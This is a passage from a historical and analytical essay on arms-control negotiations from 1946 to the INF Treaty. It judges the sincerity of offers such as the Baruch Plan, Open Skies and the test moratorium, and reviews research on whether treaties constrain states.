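Secondary accounts disagree about that second vote. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, but Holloway places it in the Atomic Energy Commission, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Holloway must be right, because those figures account for all twelve of the Commission's members. A paper from the Eisenhower Library, in an online collection kept by the human rights group ICAAD, also gives ten votes in favour but mentions only the Soviet abstention, so it accounts for only eleven members.

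The date is less certain. The Eisenhower Library paper gives 30 December, while Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives 31 December. The Commission most likely voted on the 30th and sent its report the next day, since the covering letter listed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) is dated 31 December. Wu dates the report to December 1947, which must be a misprint, because the Council was already debating it in February 1947.

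The Soviet abstention blocked nothing in the Commission, where Moscow had no veto, but Moscow did have one in the Security Council, and the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report. In May 1948 the Commission admitted in its third report that the talks had reached a stalemate.

### What historians think each side wanted

Few historians now believe that either government was trying hard to reach an agreement by the end of 1946. Historians disagree about whether the American plan was ever a serious offer.

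The harshest account is Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), which, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that Baruch designed his plan to be an "obvious propaganda ploy". Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, the account Zaidi and Dafoe rely on most, gives more weight to Baruch's vanity and hawkish opinions. In 1974, Barton Bernstein divided the blame more evenly, concluding that neither government would take the risks the other required.

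Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept the Gromyko Plan, but wanted it for propaganda and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme. Holloway's reading of Stalin's papers supports this view. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

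Maddock's case is stronger for the negotiations than for the plan. Baruch and his advisers made little effort to bargain, and they made sure that Moscow would get the blame if the talks failed. But most of the evidence suggests that Baruch was willing to accept a refusal rather than hoping for one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he thought that his plan was the most the United States could safely offer. If Moscow refused, the United States would keep a monopoly that he expected to last for decades. He would probably have gone through with the plan if Moscow had accepted it, so by the usual definition the offer was sincere.

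His expectation about the monopoly was wrong. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Groves controlled the secret information needed for any estimate, so few people could challenge him. If Truman and Baruch had believed Bush and Conant, they might have valued a deal more.

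Stalin would presumably have been delighted if the Americans had accepted his plan and destroyed their bombs. But if Gromyko was right about him, he would then have gone on building his own. Such an offer is insincere even though the person making it would welcome acceptance, and it is more dangerous to accept than a proposal made only for show.

The evidence against Stalin is thinner than the evidence against Baruch. Historians of the American side can read memoranda, diaries and committee minutes, whereas most of the cables Holloway describes come from the last three months of 1946. They do not show what Stalin said when he approved the June plan. Gromyko gave his verdict as an old man, recalling a dictator he had served. The crash programme is better evidence, but the United States was making bombs too, and even a government that wanted a treaty would have been reluctant to stop work before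 the treaty was agreed.

### Believers, careerists and cynics

Zaidi and Dafoe focus more on the sincerity of individuals than on that of governments. They find that the people who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed in it, while others supported international control for reasons of their own. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his department and away from Congress. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his strongest appeal for an agreement with Moscow just before he retired, when it could no longer hurt his career and might improve his reputation.

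Some officials with little faith in cooperation also backed the plan because it was popular and seemed safe. Zaidi and Dafoe think their support was crucial, since they had more influence than the scientists, but it did not last. Truman was interested enough at the start of 1946 to let an American proposal go ahead. Then a Soviet spy ring was discovered in February, a dispute arose over Soviet troops in Iran, and fear of Soviet designs on Turkey grew. By their account, his administration had given up on international control by the middle of the year, around the time of Baruch's speech, and continued the talks only for propaganda.

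Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, so removing one or two of its causes would have made no difference. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have frightened the Soviets. Any sequence of stages for carrying out the plan would have favoured one side at some point. Stalin wanted a bomb, and the Americans thought they could stay ahead in an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors.

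They are probably right about the plans that were on the table. However, it is easy to conclude that a failure was overdetermined, and they admit that they are working from a single case. Both governments also proposed to abolish atomic weapons altogether. The argument that this was hopeless in 1946 is weaker evidence about whether the two governments could have agreed on something smaller.

### Scoring the two plans

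An observer in 1946 had only the public record, not Stalin's cables or Baruch's private papers. Using the six marks, that observer might have scored the plans as follows.

| Mark | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the end, low at the start | Low, as there were no Soviet bombs to destroy |
| Precision | Detailed on the Authority, no date for giving up bombs | Exact deadlines, vague on control |
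| Response to acceptance | Neither side accepted | Neither side accepted |
| Checkability | Strong | Very weak in June, a little better by November |
| Machinery | An authority with its own staff, plants and laboratories | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Conduct | Bomb production and testing continued | Little that outsiders could see |

The American plan scores much higher, which is consistent with its first authors having meant it. But it would have scored almost the same in December as in March, although the American government had lost interest by December. The marks are easier to apply to a text than to the people presenting it. The best public clue to the change was American conduct. In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Marshall Islands before invited observers.

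Congress sent a more mixed signal that summer. The Atomic Energy Act forbade officials to share information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place. Wu thinks this may have made foreigners doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly. But the act also provided that a future treaty on international control would override it wherever the two conflicted.

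The American plan also gets too much credit for being verifiable. A government sends a costly signal when it offers to undergo inspection, but the United States had already published an official account of how it made the bomb. Foreign inspectors would therefore have learned much less from American plants in Tennessee than from Soviet sites in the Urals. Even a government that did not intend to disarm could have proposed the same inspections, because its rival had more to lose from them.

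The low Soviet score agrees with what historians now think of Stalin, but it would have been just as low if he had been sincere. In 1946 the Soviet Union was struggling to build its first experimental reactor. A Soviet leader who wanted a ban would still have hesitated to let foreigners see how far behind the country was and which sites to bomb in a war.

The marks are least reliable for Molotov's November offer of inspection bodies. The offer raises the Soviet score, and an observer would reasonably have taken it as a sign of movement, but the cables show that it began as a reply to American criticism. Baruch could have found out whether it was anything more by accepting it in principle and pressing for details, such as which sites inspectors could visit and whether a veto could keep them out. Instead, he pressed for a vote on his own text. The Soviet Union presented further proposals on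 control in June 1947. By the middle of that year even Oppenheimer had lost faith in the talks, and he went to ask Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from them.

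## From the 1955 proposals to the 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has tested a weapon in those environments since. The treaty came out of talks that both superpowers had used for years to embarrass each other. In 1961 the American Secretary of State had recommended much the same ban as a way of making Moscow look bad. Talks that governments hold for propaganda can therefore end in restraint. It is less clear whether the talks helped produce that restraint or were simply under way when both sides came to want it.

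### The Soviet offer of 10 May 1955

In June 1954, the year after Stalin's death, Britain and France proposed to disarm in stages, abolishing nuclear weapons last. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the Soviet Union first rejected the plan, then accepted it in September as a basis for talks. In February 1955 it again demanded the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, but it returned to the plan in March. In April the British and French offered to start abolishing nuclear weapons once three-quarters of the cuts in conventional forces were complete, rather than all of them. The Soviet delegate criticised this offer for weeks before accepting it on 10 May.

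According to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament, the British minister Anthony Nutting told the House of Commons in June that Moscow had also accepted the Western ceilings on the armed forces of all five great powers, including 650,000 men each for Britain and France. It had agreed for the first time to a single inspection body whose powers would grow as disarmament went on. Nutting called this an important step forward, but he could not tell whether the inspectors would have enough power to catch a cheat.

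In the same document Moscow admitted that a government could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors. Western governments had said so for years, and the admission ended Soviet demands for a ban without inspection. But Moscow was now proposing to abolish these weapons even though it accepted that nobody could be sure they were gone. It suggested building trust first by placing inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they would notice an army massing for a surprise attack. It also became the first great power to propose a ban on nuclear tests.

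Much of the plan was unrealistic or one-sided. Each of its two stages would last only a year. Inspectors would have free access only to certain "objects of control", which the Soviet delegates did not specify. The Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would deal with violations. The United States would also have to close its foreign bases.

The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he was "gratified" that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. Six days later the Western delegates suspended the talks, over Soviet objections, until after a July summit in Geneva. There the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a new version that dropped the timetable and the closing of bases. It added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller powers, which would have stopped West Germany from building the 500,000-man army NATO wanted. Even so, according to the US State Department's *Telegram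 From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, the Soviet side suggested recording that the great powers now agreed on their own force levels. The Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended that spring.

On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, announced a "reservation" on everything the United States had proposed before the summit. Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* that this covered cuts in conventional arms, the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons, and the stages of disarmament. He wanted Washington to lift the reservation, partly because an international forum would not wait while officials at home made up their minds.

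In November an MP asked which parts of the Soviet offer the British government accepted. Harold Macmillan, the Foreign Secretary, defended the Western position in Hansard (1955) by replying that the Western proposals had always depended on effective inspection, and that Moscow had not agreed to it. This was true, but a government that wanted the deal would have pressed for inspection, and the United States instead suspended the parts of the Western proposals that Moscow had accepted. When Soviet delegates complained of a retreat, a Western delegate recorded by the United Nations (1956) replied that Moscow had retreated too. One of his examples was that it no longer insisted on political settlements before large-scale disarmament, although dropping that demand should have made agreement easier.

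### Bluff or deadlock

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to explain why the 1955 proposals failed. Theorists often treat arms talks as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both governments would rather disarm together than arm together, but each is tempted to cheat. Inspection or a habit of answering restraint with restraint can make a deal workable in that situation. Evangelista thinks the two governments were instead in Deadlock in 1955, because the United States did not want an agreement. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers an arms race to any available treaty, so better inspection and friendly gestures will not help.

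Some of the evidence took decades to emerge. In June 1955 Defence Secretary Charles Wilson sent Eisenhower a memorandum on Stassen's disarmament plans. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to release much of it, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989.

Those who think Moscow was bluffing can point to the bomber display that the Soviet air force held outside the capital on 3 July, about two weeks before the summit. Bloomfield and colleagues think the air force probably flew every available aircraft of its three new types to make a small force look large. Many Western observers believed the West was about to lose its lead. A government that expected foreign inspectors within a year or two would hardly have taken this risk. The Soviet missile programme was also speeding up, and employment in research and development institutions rose by 23 per cent between July 1955 and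 December 1956.

Evangelista's finding that Washington would have refused a sincere offer doesn't refute this, because it cannot show that the offer was sincere. He also warns against misreading Soviet boasts. Soviet officials who favoured arms control often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to safely accept limits on its weapons, and some Western analysts took such claims as proof of real confidence.

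Bloomfield and colleagues, who worked without the American papers, doubted that Moscow saw full disarmament as a vital interest, since that would have meant giving up the missiles with which it hoped to overtake the United States. But they thought Moscow took smaller measures seriously for the first time since the war. That is probably the best reading, and it means that the West ignored the useful smaller measures in the proposal along with the rest.

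### Open Skies

The summit that postponed these talks also produced the best-known American offer of the period. Eisenhower had been reluctant to attend. In February 1955 he told his advisers that talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, which surrendered its weapons to the Romans and was then attacked. But by spring the allies and the public were demanding a meeting, and he needed something to propose.

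Eisenhower's assistant Nelson Rockefeller gathered eleven specialists at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, for six days in June. According to CNA, their task was to explore "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities" before the summit. Among other things, they suggested a convention that would let any country's aircraft fly over any other country for peaceful purposes. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, wrote that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the panel's good ideas. But according to Goodpaster (1955), in *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower on 16 July that "photographic inspection" seemed very promising.

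Four days later Eisenhower had breakfast with Macmillan and the British Prime Minister, Anthony Eden, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955). Eisenhower said that he would accept flights over both the United States and the Soviet Union. He did not think the United States would lose anything, because the Russians already knew where American bases were. At lunch he asked Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a friend from the war, whether Moscow could accept inspection of airfields, bombers and missile factories. Zhukov agreed in principle, though Eisenhower had not mentioned inspection from the air.

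On 21 July Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Bulganin, who was chairing the session, said his government would study the proposal. At the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Khrushchev thought the plan was impractical and mainly propaganda. The US State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let the intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had.

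Khrushchev was right that Open Skies would gather intelligence, but the United States would have gained much more from it than the Soviet Union. American maps and newspapers already showed most of what a Soviet camera could find, while the United States knew little about the Soviet interior and wanted targets for its bombers. The plan also left out the territory of America's allies, where the United States kept many of its forces. Khrushchev also had a reason he could not give, which was that two weeks after the air display, American photographs would have shown how few bombers he had.

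Khrushchev was also right to call the offer propaganda, but Eisenhower meant it. If Moscow accepted, he would get his photographs and some protection against surprise attack, and if it refused, the Soviet Union would seem to have something to hide. He would have been content with either answer, much as Baruch had been in 1946, so he had no need to bluff. CNA and several historians conclude that he would have kept to the plan if Moscow had agreed.

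The offer was sincere but not fair, and CNA thinks that the surprise announcement and the manoeuvre with Zhukov hurt its chances. A more tactful approach probably would not have saved it. The American U-2 spy plane first flew that August and within a year was photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Moscow softened its refusal in November 1956, offering to allow aerial photography within 800 kilometres of the line dividing the two alliances in Europe. An Open Skies treaty followed in 1992, although the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

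### The moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intensive series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower complained that Moscow had made its promise in "bold headlines" and added "in small type" that it might test again if the United States went ahead.

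The announcement required no immediate sacrifice from Moscow, but it changed American policy. In April Dulles told Eisenhower that the world saw the United States as militaristic, and that foreign anger about testing shielded the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. The Pentagon expected a pause to hurt the United States. James Killian, the President's science adviser, thought it would help, because the country was ahead and would stay ahead if everyone stopped. Eisenhower had been losing a propaganda contest, and in August he responded with a real concession, offering to suspend tests from 31 October.

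Both sides then tested as fast as they could. Eisenhower had already told the Atomic Energy Commission to add explosions to its summer series, and a second series followed in the autumn. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the deadline. Eisenhower let the two late tests pass, and said that in the rush there had been "more testing than thinking".

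The American tests that autumn also undermined the talks on a permanent ban. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. When experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer, it seemed that seismic stations could pick out blasts as small as 5 kilotons. In January 1959 Killian reported that the true limit was nearer 20 kilotons, more than the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans would need far more stations, and inspectors who could visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet officials regarded such visits as spying.

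At a White House meeting in February 1959, Douglas Dillon of the State Department said this had changed American motives. The United States had wanted an agreement at first, he said, but it no longer expected the Russians to accept one that it could sign. Propaganda had "moved into the ascendency", and the aim now was to avoid the blame.

Yet the talks made most of their progress after this. In April the United States proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev called this "deceptive to the world", but ten days later he offered to allow a limited number of inspections each year. Towards the end of the year Eisenhower suggested another meeting of experts, expecting Moscow to refuse, and Moscow agreed. The meeting went badly, because the Soviet scientists had orders to dispute any evidence that more inspection was needed. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed to ban all tests except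 underground ones too small to detect reliably. Khrushchev broadly accepted this in March, provided that both sides also gave up the small tests for four or five years without inspection. Eisenhower was willing to give them up for two years.

They never closed that gap. In May Soviet forces shot down a U-2, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Eisenhower left the problem to John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961 and wanted a treaty. American intelligence told Kennedy in April that Moscow had probably not been testing in secret, because exposure would have hurt it too much politically. His advisers still feared it might start. The United States had not been perfectly strict itself. In October 1959 Eisenhower had approved a few experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

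Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev threatened the Western position in Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, suggested proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. Moscow would have to turn down a reasonable offer, and would get the blame if it later tested in the air.

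On 30 August, before the Americans had found a way out of the moratorium, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September, and the United States followed on the 15th. The moratorium had lasted 34 months, despite much bad faith in the talks on a treaty to replace it.

### After Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments exchanged letters to try to avoid a nuclear war. Some letters took hours to arrive. Khrushchev finally had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, which was quicker than sending it through the embassies.

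The hotline was a direct response to this problem, although the idea was older. Both governments had included better communication between leaders in their 1962 plans for general and complete disarmament. After the crisis they pursued it separately from those plans, and their delegates to the Geneva disarmament conference signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. They chose printed messages because a leader might mishear a spoken one or answer it too quickly. In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin used the link during the Six-Day War, partly to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean.

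The test ban took more bargaining. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing Kennedy would settle for that. Kennedy's negotiators asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an arrangement he had rejected in 1959 and 1962. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days.

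They could work so quickly because they no longer had to discuss inspection. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off light, sound waves, a pulse of radio energy and radioactive dust that drifts across borders. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting such dust over the Pacific. Each side could monitor the ban from outside the other's territory, so the treaty has no inspectors and no organisation to run it. The dispute over three inspections or seven had concerned underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

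The fright over Cuba is the usual explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, but other pressures arrived at about the same time, so historians cannot isolate the effect of the crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so stopping meant giving up less than it would have in 1959. People in many countries were worried about fallout in their children's milk. Moscow was also quarrelling openly with China, which was working on a bomb, and Bloomfield and colleagues thought that a shared fear of China had brought the superpowers closer.

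The years of talks contributed to the treaty in at least one way. CNA argues that the moratorium had taught both governments which tests they could detect, and that this helped set the treaty's limits. Rusk's 1961 suggestion was essentially the deal reached in 1963. He had meant it as a trap, but by 1963 it was a familiar and workable proposal that Khrushchev could accept.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout and made it harder to study how large weapons behave in the atmosphere, but it did not slow the arms race much. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. They used these later tests to develop the small multiple warheads that SALT I left uncapped. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and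 China until 1980.

### The six marks from 1955 to 1963

| Mark | Soviet offer, May 1955 | Open Skies | Moratorium | Hotline | Test ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High if carried out | Low for Washington | Low at first, then rising | Very low | Moderate |
| Precision | Exact on troops, vague on inspection | Little detail at first | Clear, but no agreed text | Exact | Exact |
| Response to acceptance | Washington withdrew the terms Moscow had accepted | Moscow refused | Both stopped, Moscow three days late | Both built it | Treaty within weeks |
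| Checkability | Partial | Strong | Strong above ground, weak below | Strong | Strong |
| Machinery | One inspection body | None yet | Talks in Geneva | Circuits and operators | None |
| Conduct | Soviet troop cuts, faster missile work | Secret American flights | No large tests for 34 months | In use by 1967 | Testing moved underground |

The third mark is the most informative for 1955, and it counts against the United States. Moscow accepted figures that the West had been urging on it, and Washington then withdrew them. The first mark is easy to misread because the Soviet Union was already cutting its ground forces, by some two million men in 1955 and 1956. Its agreement to a lower ceiling was therefore partly a promise to do what it had already decided to do.

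Verification machinery mattered less than the checklist suggests. The test ban has none, yet it has lasted for more than sixty years because each side can detect violations itself. Anyone applying the checklist in 1958 would have thought the moratorium flimsy, but it held for almost three years, probably because each government expected political damage if it tested first.

Open Skies scores fairly well even though the offer had no chance of being accepted. The scores do not measure whether the other government could accept an offer without serious harm to its own interests.

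### What CNA found in three cases

CNA's 2023 study tried to find out when rivals agree. It compared Open Skies, the moratorium and the bargain over NATO's nuclear weapons that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and asked seven questions about each. One was whether the attempt succeeded. The other six, with CNA's answers, were:

| Question | Open Skies (failed) | Moratorium at first (held) | Moratorium by 1961 (failed) | NATO bargain (succeeded) |
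|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did US officials think cheating would be easy to hide? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Did one side seem likely to gain more? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Were US officials thinking of the long term? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did both sides see a common threat? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did the US government support cooperation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, after a division |
| Did the outcome depend on more than two states? | No | No | No | No |

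CNA concluded that the first three factors drove the outcomes. By its account, rivals cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating would be hard to hide.

This is all plausible, but the table supports it less well than CNA suggests. Only the long-term view matches the result in every column. Cheating and relative gain each fail to match in one column, as do the common threat and the support of the US government, which CNA left off its list. CNA is also inconsistent about who stood to gain from the moratorium. It says in one place that experts disagreed, which would fit its theory, and in another that the United States clearly stood to gain more. CNA chose the cases partly for their outcomes, and most of its questions concern what American officials believed. Three cases can suggest what to look for in a negotiation,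 but they cannot show which factor matters most.

The long-term view may also result from failure more than cause it. Dillon said in 1959 that propaganda had come first because American officials no longer expected a treaty they could sign. Kennedy had reached the same conclusion after Vienna when he began planning how to shift the blame. Advising such officials to think further ahead would not have given them an acceptable agreement.

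The 1963 treaty, which CNA did not examine as a case, also fits its finding about cheating, since the two sides agreed once they had set aside the tests that either side could hide. But a ban on atmospheric tests would have been almost as easy to police in April 1959, when Khrushchev rejected it.

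## Whether signed agreements change what states do

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have kept the 1963 nuclear test ban, but they may have found it easy to keep because they could still test underground. A government that honours a treaty like this may be refraining from something it would otherwise have done, or it may be doing what it had planned anyway. Its conduct after signing, the last of the six marks, looks the same in both cases.

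### Compliance and depth

In the early 1990s several lawyers and political scientists, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with their treaties and that the threat of punishment contributes little to this. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen events, and argued that consultation resolves them better than sanctions do.

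Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good compliance record proves little, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and then counts no more wrong notes at its concerts than at a rival district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

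They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe depth directly, so they suggest comparing the treaty's terms with the situation at signing, or with a projection of the recent trend. By this measure the SALT agreements were shallow. SALT II, for instance, would have let each side increase its number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985.

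Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and would both gain by cutting them, though each would gain more by cheating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as the cuts get deeper. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but the naval treaty of 1922 fits the pattern, since it was unusually ambitious and its members broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a limit of 33,000.

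A treaty can still change what a government does after signing. Officials build budgets and staffs around it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States created an inspection agency in 1988 for the treaty on medium-range missiles, which later handled the START treaties as well. A treaty can also enter domestic law and bind officials who had no part in signing it. Reputation may matter most. Downs and Jones call it the "linchpin" of the dominant theory of how states cooperate without an enforcer.

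### One set of data, two answers

There are too few arms treaties for useful statistics, so one of the best-known quantitative disputes about selection concerns the International Monetary Fund. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

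Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed imposed payment restrictions in 26 per cent of the years observed, while countries that had not signed did so in 76 per cent. But among the countries that signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing, partly because the IMF discouraged countries from signing until they had removed most of their restrictions.

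Von Stein then modelled states' decisions to sign together with their later conduct, to allow for causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect on that conduct.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, which argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, and once they have staked their reputation, they try harder to comply when it becomes inconvenient. Even a country that lifts its restrictions before signing may be doing so because of the treaty.

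They also objected to von Stein's statistics. By their account, her model cut the estimated effect from 27 points to 13, but most of the drop came from other changes, especially in how the model handled the time since a country's last restriction. Correcting for selection alone lowered the estimate by only three or four points. They argued that one of her variables predicted signing so perfectly that it made the estimates unreliable. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to the original 27 points.

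This does not fully answer von Stein, because researchers can match countries only on things they have measured. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, thought that all the methods used until then had significant limitations. Article VIII probably has some effect, though far less than the raw gap of 50 points. An arms treaty may have less effect, because banks and traders notice quickly when a country blocks payments, while a government can hide a weapons laboratory for years.

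### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. It provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The treaty was shallow for the United States, because President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in November 1969 and the army was already destroying its stocks. It would have been deep for the Soviet Union, which broke it. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-research organisation, as cover for a larger weapons programme. Common estimates put the whole programme at about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, who had run Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said it could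 have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production season.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists accepted that account. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders pressed Gorbachev about it in private, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an illegal programme. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States the same year.

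The lack of inspection also hurt the side that complied, because the United States had no way of proving to Moscow that it had given up its programme. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were still running one in secret.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that verification is essential. The convention shows that a determined government can ignore a treaty that has no verification. But inspectors might still have missed Biopreparat, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and the Soviet Union had many closed sites. The United States rejected a later plan for verifying compliance with the convention, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets.

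The convention had some effect on countries that meant to keep it. It requires members to ban germ weapons at home, and under a 1989 American law anyone who makes them can go to prison for life. That ban binds later officials more tightly than Nixon's announcement, which another president could have reversed.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles and counted them. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of missile plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. But the treaty let each side keep the nuclear warheads it had taken off the missiles.

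This was a deep agreement when measured against the forces of 1987, but Downs and colleagues are not sure that it really was, because the Soviet political system was changing so fast that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without a treaty. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014), a history based on American, Soviet and European documents, supports their doubt. It attributes the treaty to Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on nuclear equality, and traces that decision to new ideas and personal relationships.

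The objection is much weaker for the United States, whose political system did not change. It scrapped missiles it had only begun to deploy in 1983, and for three decades it fielded no others of that kind. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had forbidden. That timing is hard to explain unless the treaty had been constraining what the United States did.

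The treaty collapsed over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the United States, Russia began testing it in about 2008, seven years after the inspections had ended on schedule. Washington made the accusation public in July 2014. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under the limit and that American missile-defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. American officials also disliked that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles in large numbers.

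Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts the INF system among those with no known major failure, because the United States detected the attempted violation. But Russia kept the missile despite being caught, and the United States withdrew from the treaty only five years after its public accusation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group hostile to most arms control, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The complaint is fair in this case, although the treaty's critics had no better way to make Russia give up the missile.

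Even so, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among the agreements that made East–West competition more predictable, so an agreement can have substantial effects over thirty years before it fails.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rivals don't use inspection more often if it works this well. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack the inspected country or outbuild it. There may be no amount of inspection that satisfies both governments.

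Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period a secret effort has a chance *λ* of producing the weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is the gain from having the weapon, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *S* is the reward for compliance, which a state loses if its rival finds out. Ignoring the discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

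[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

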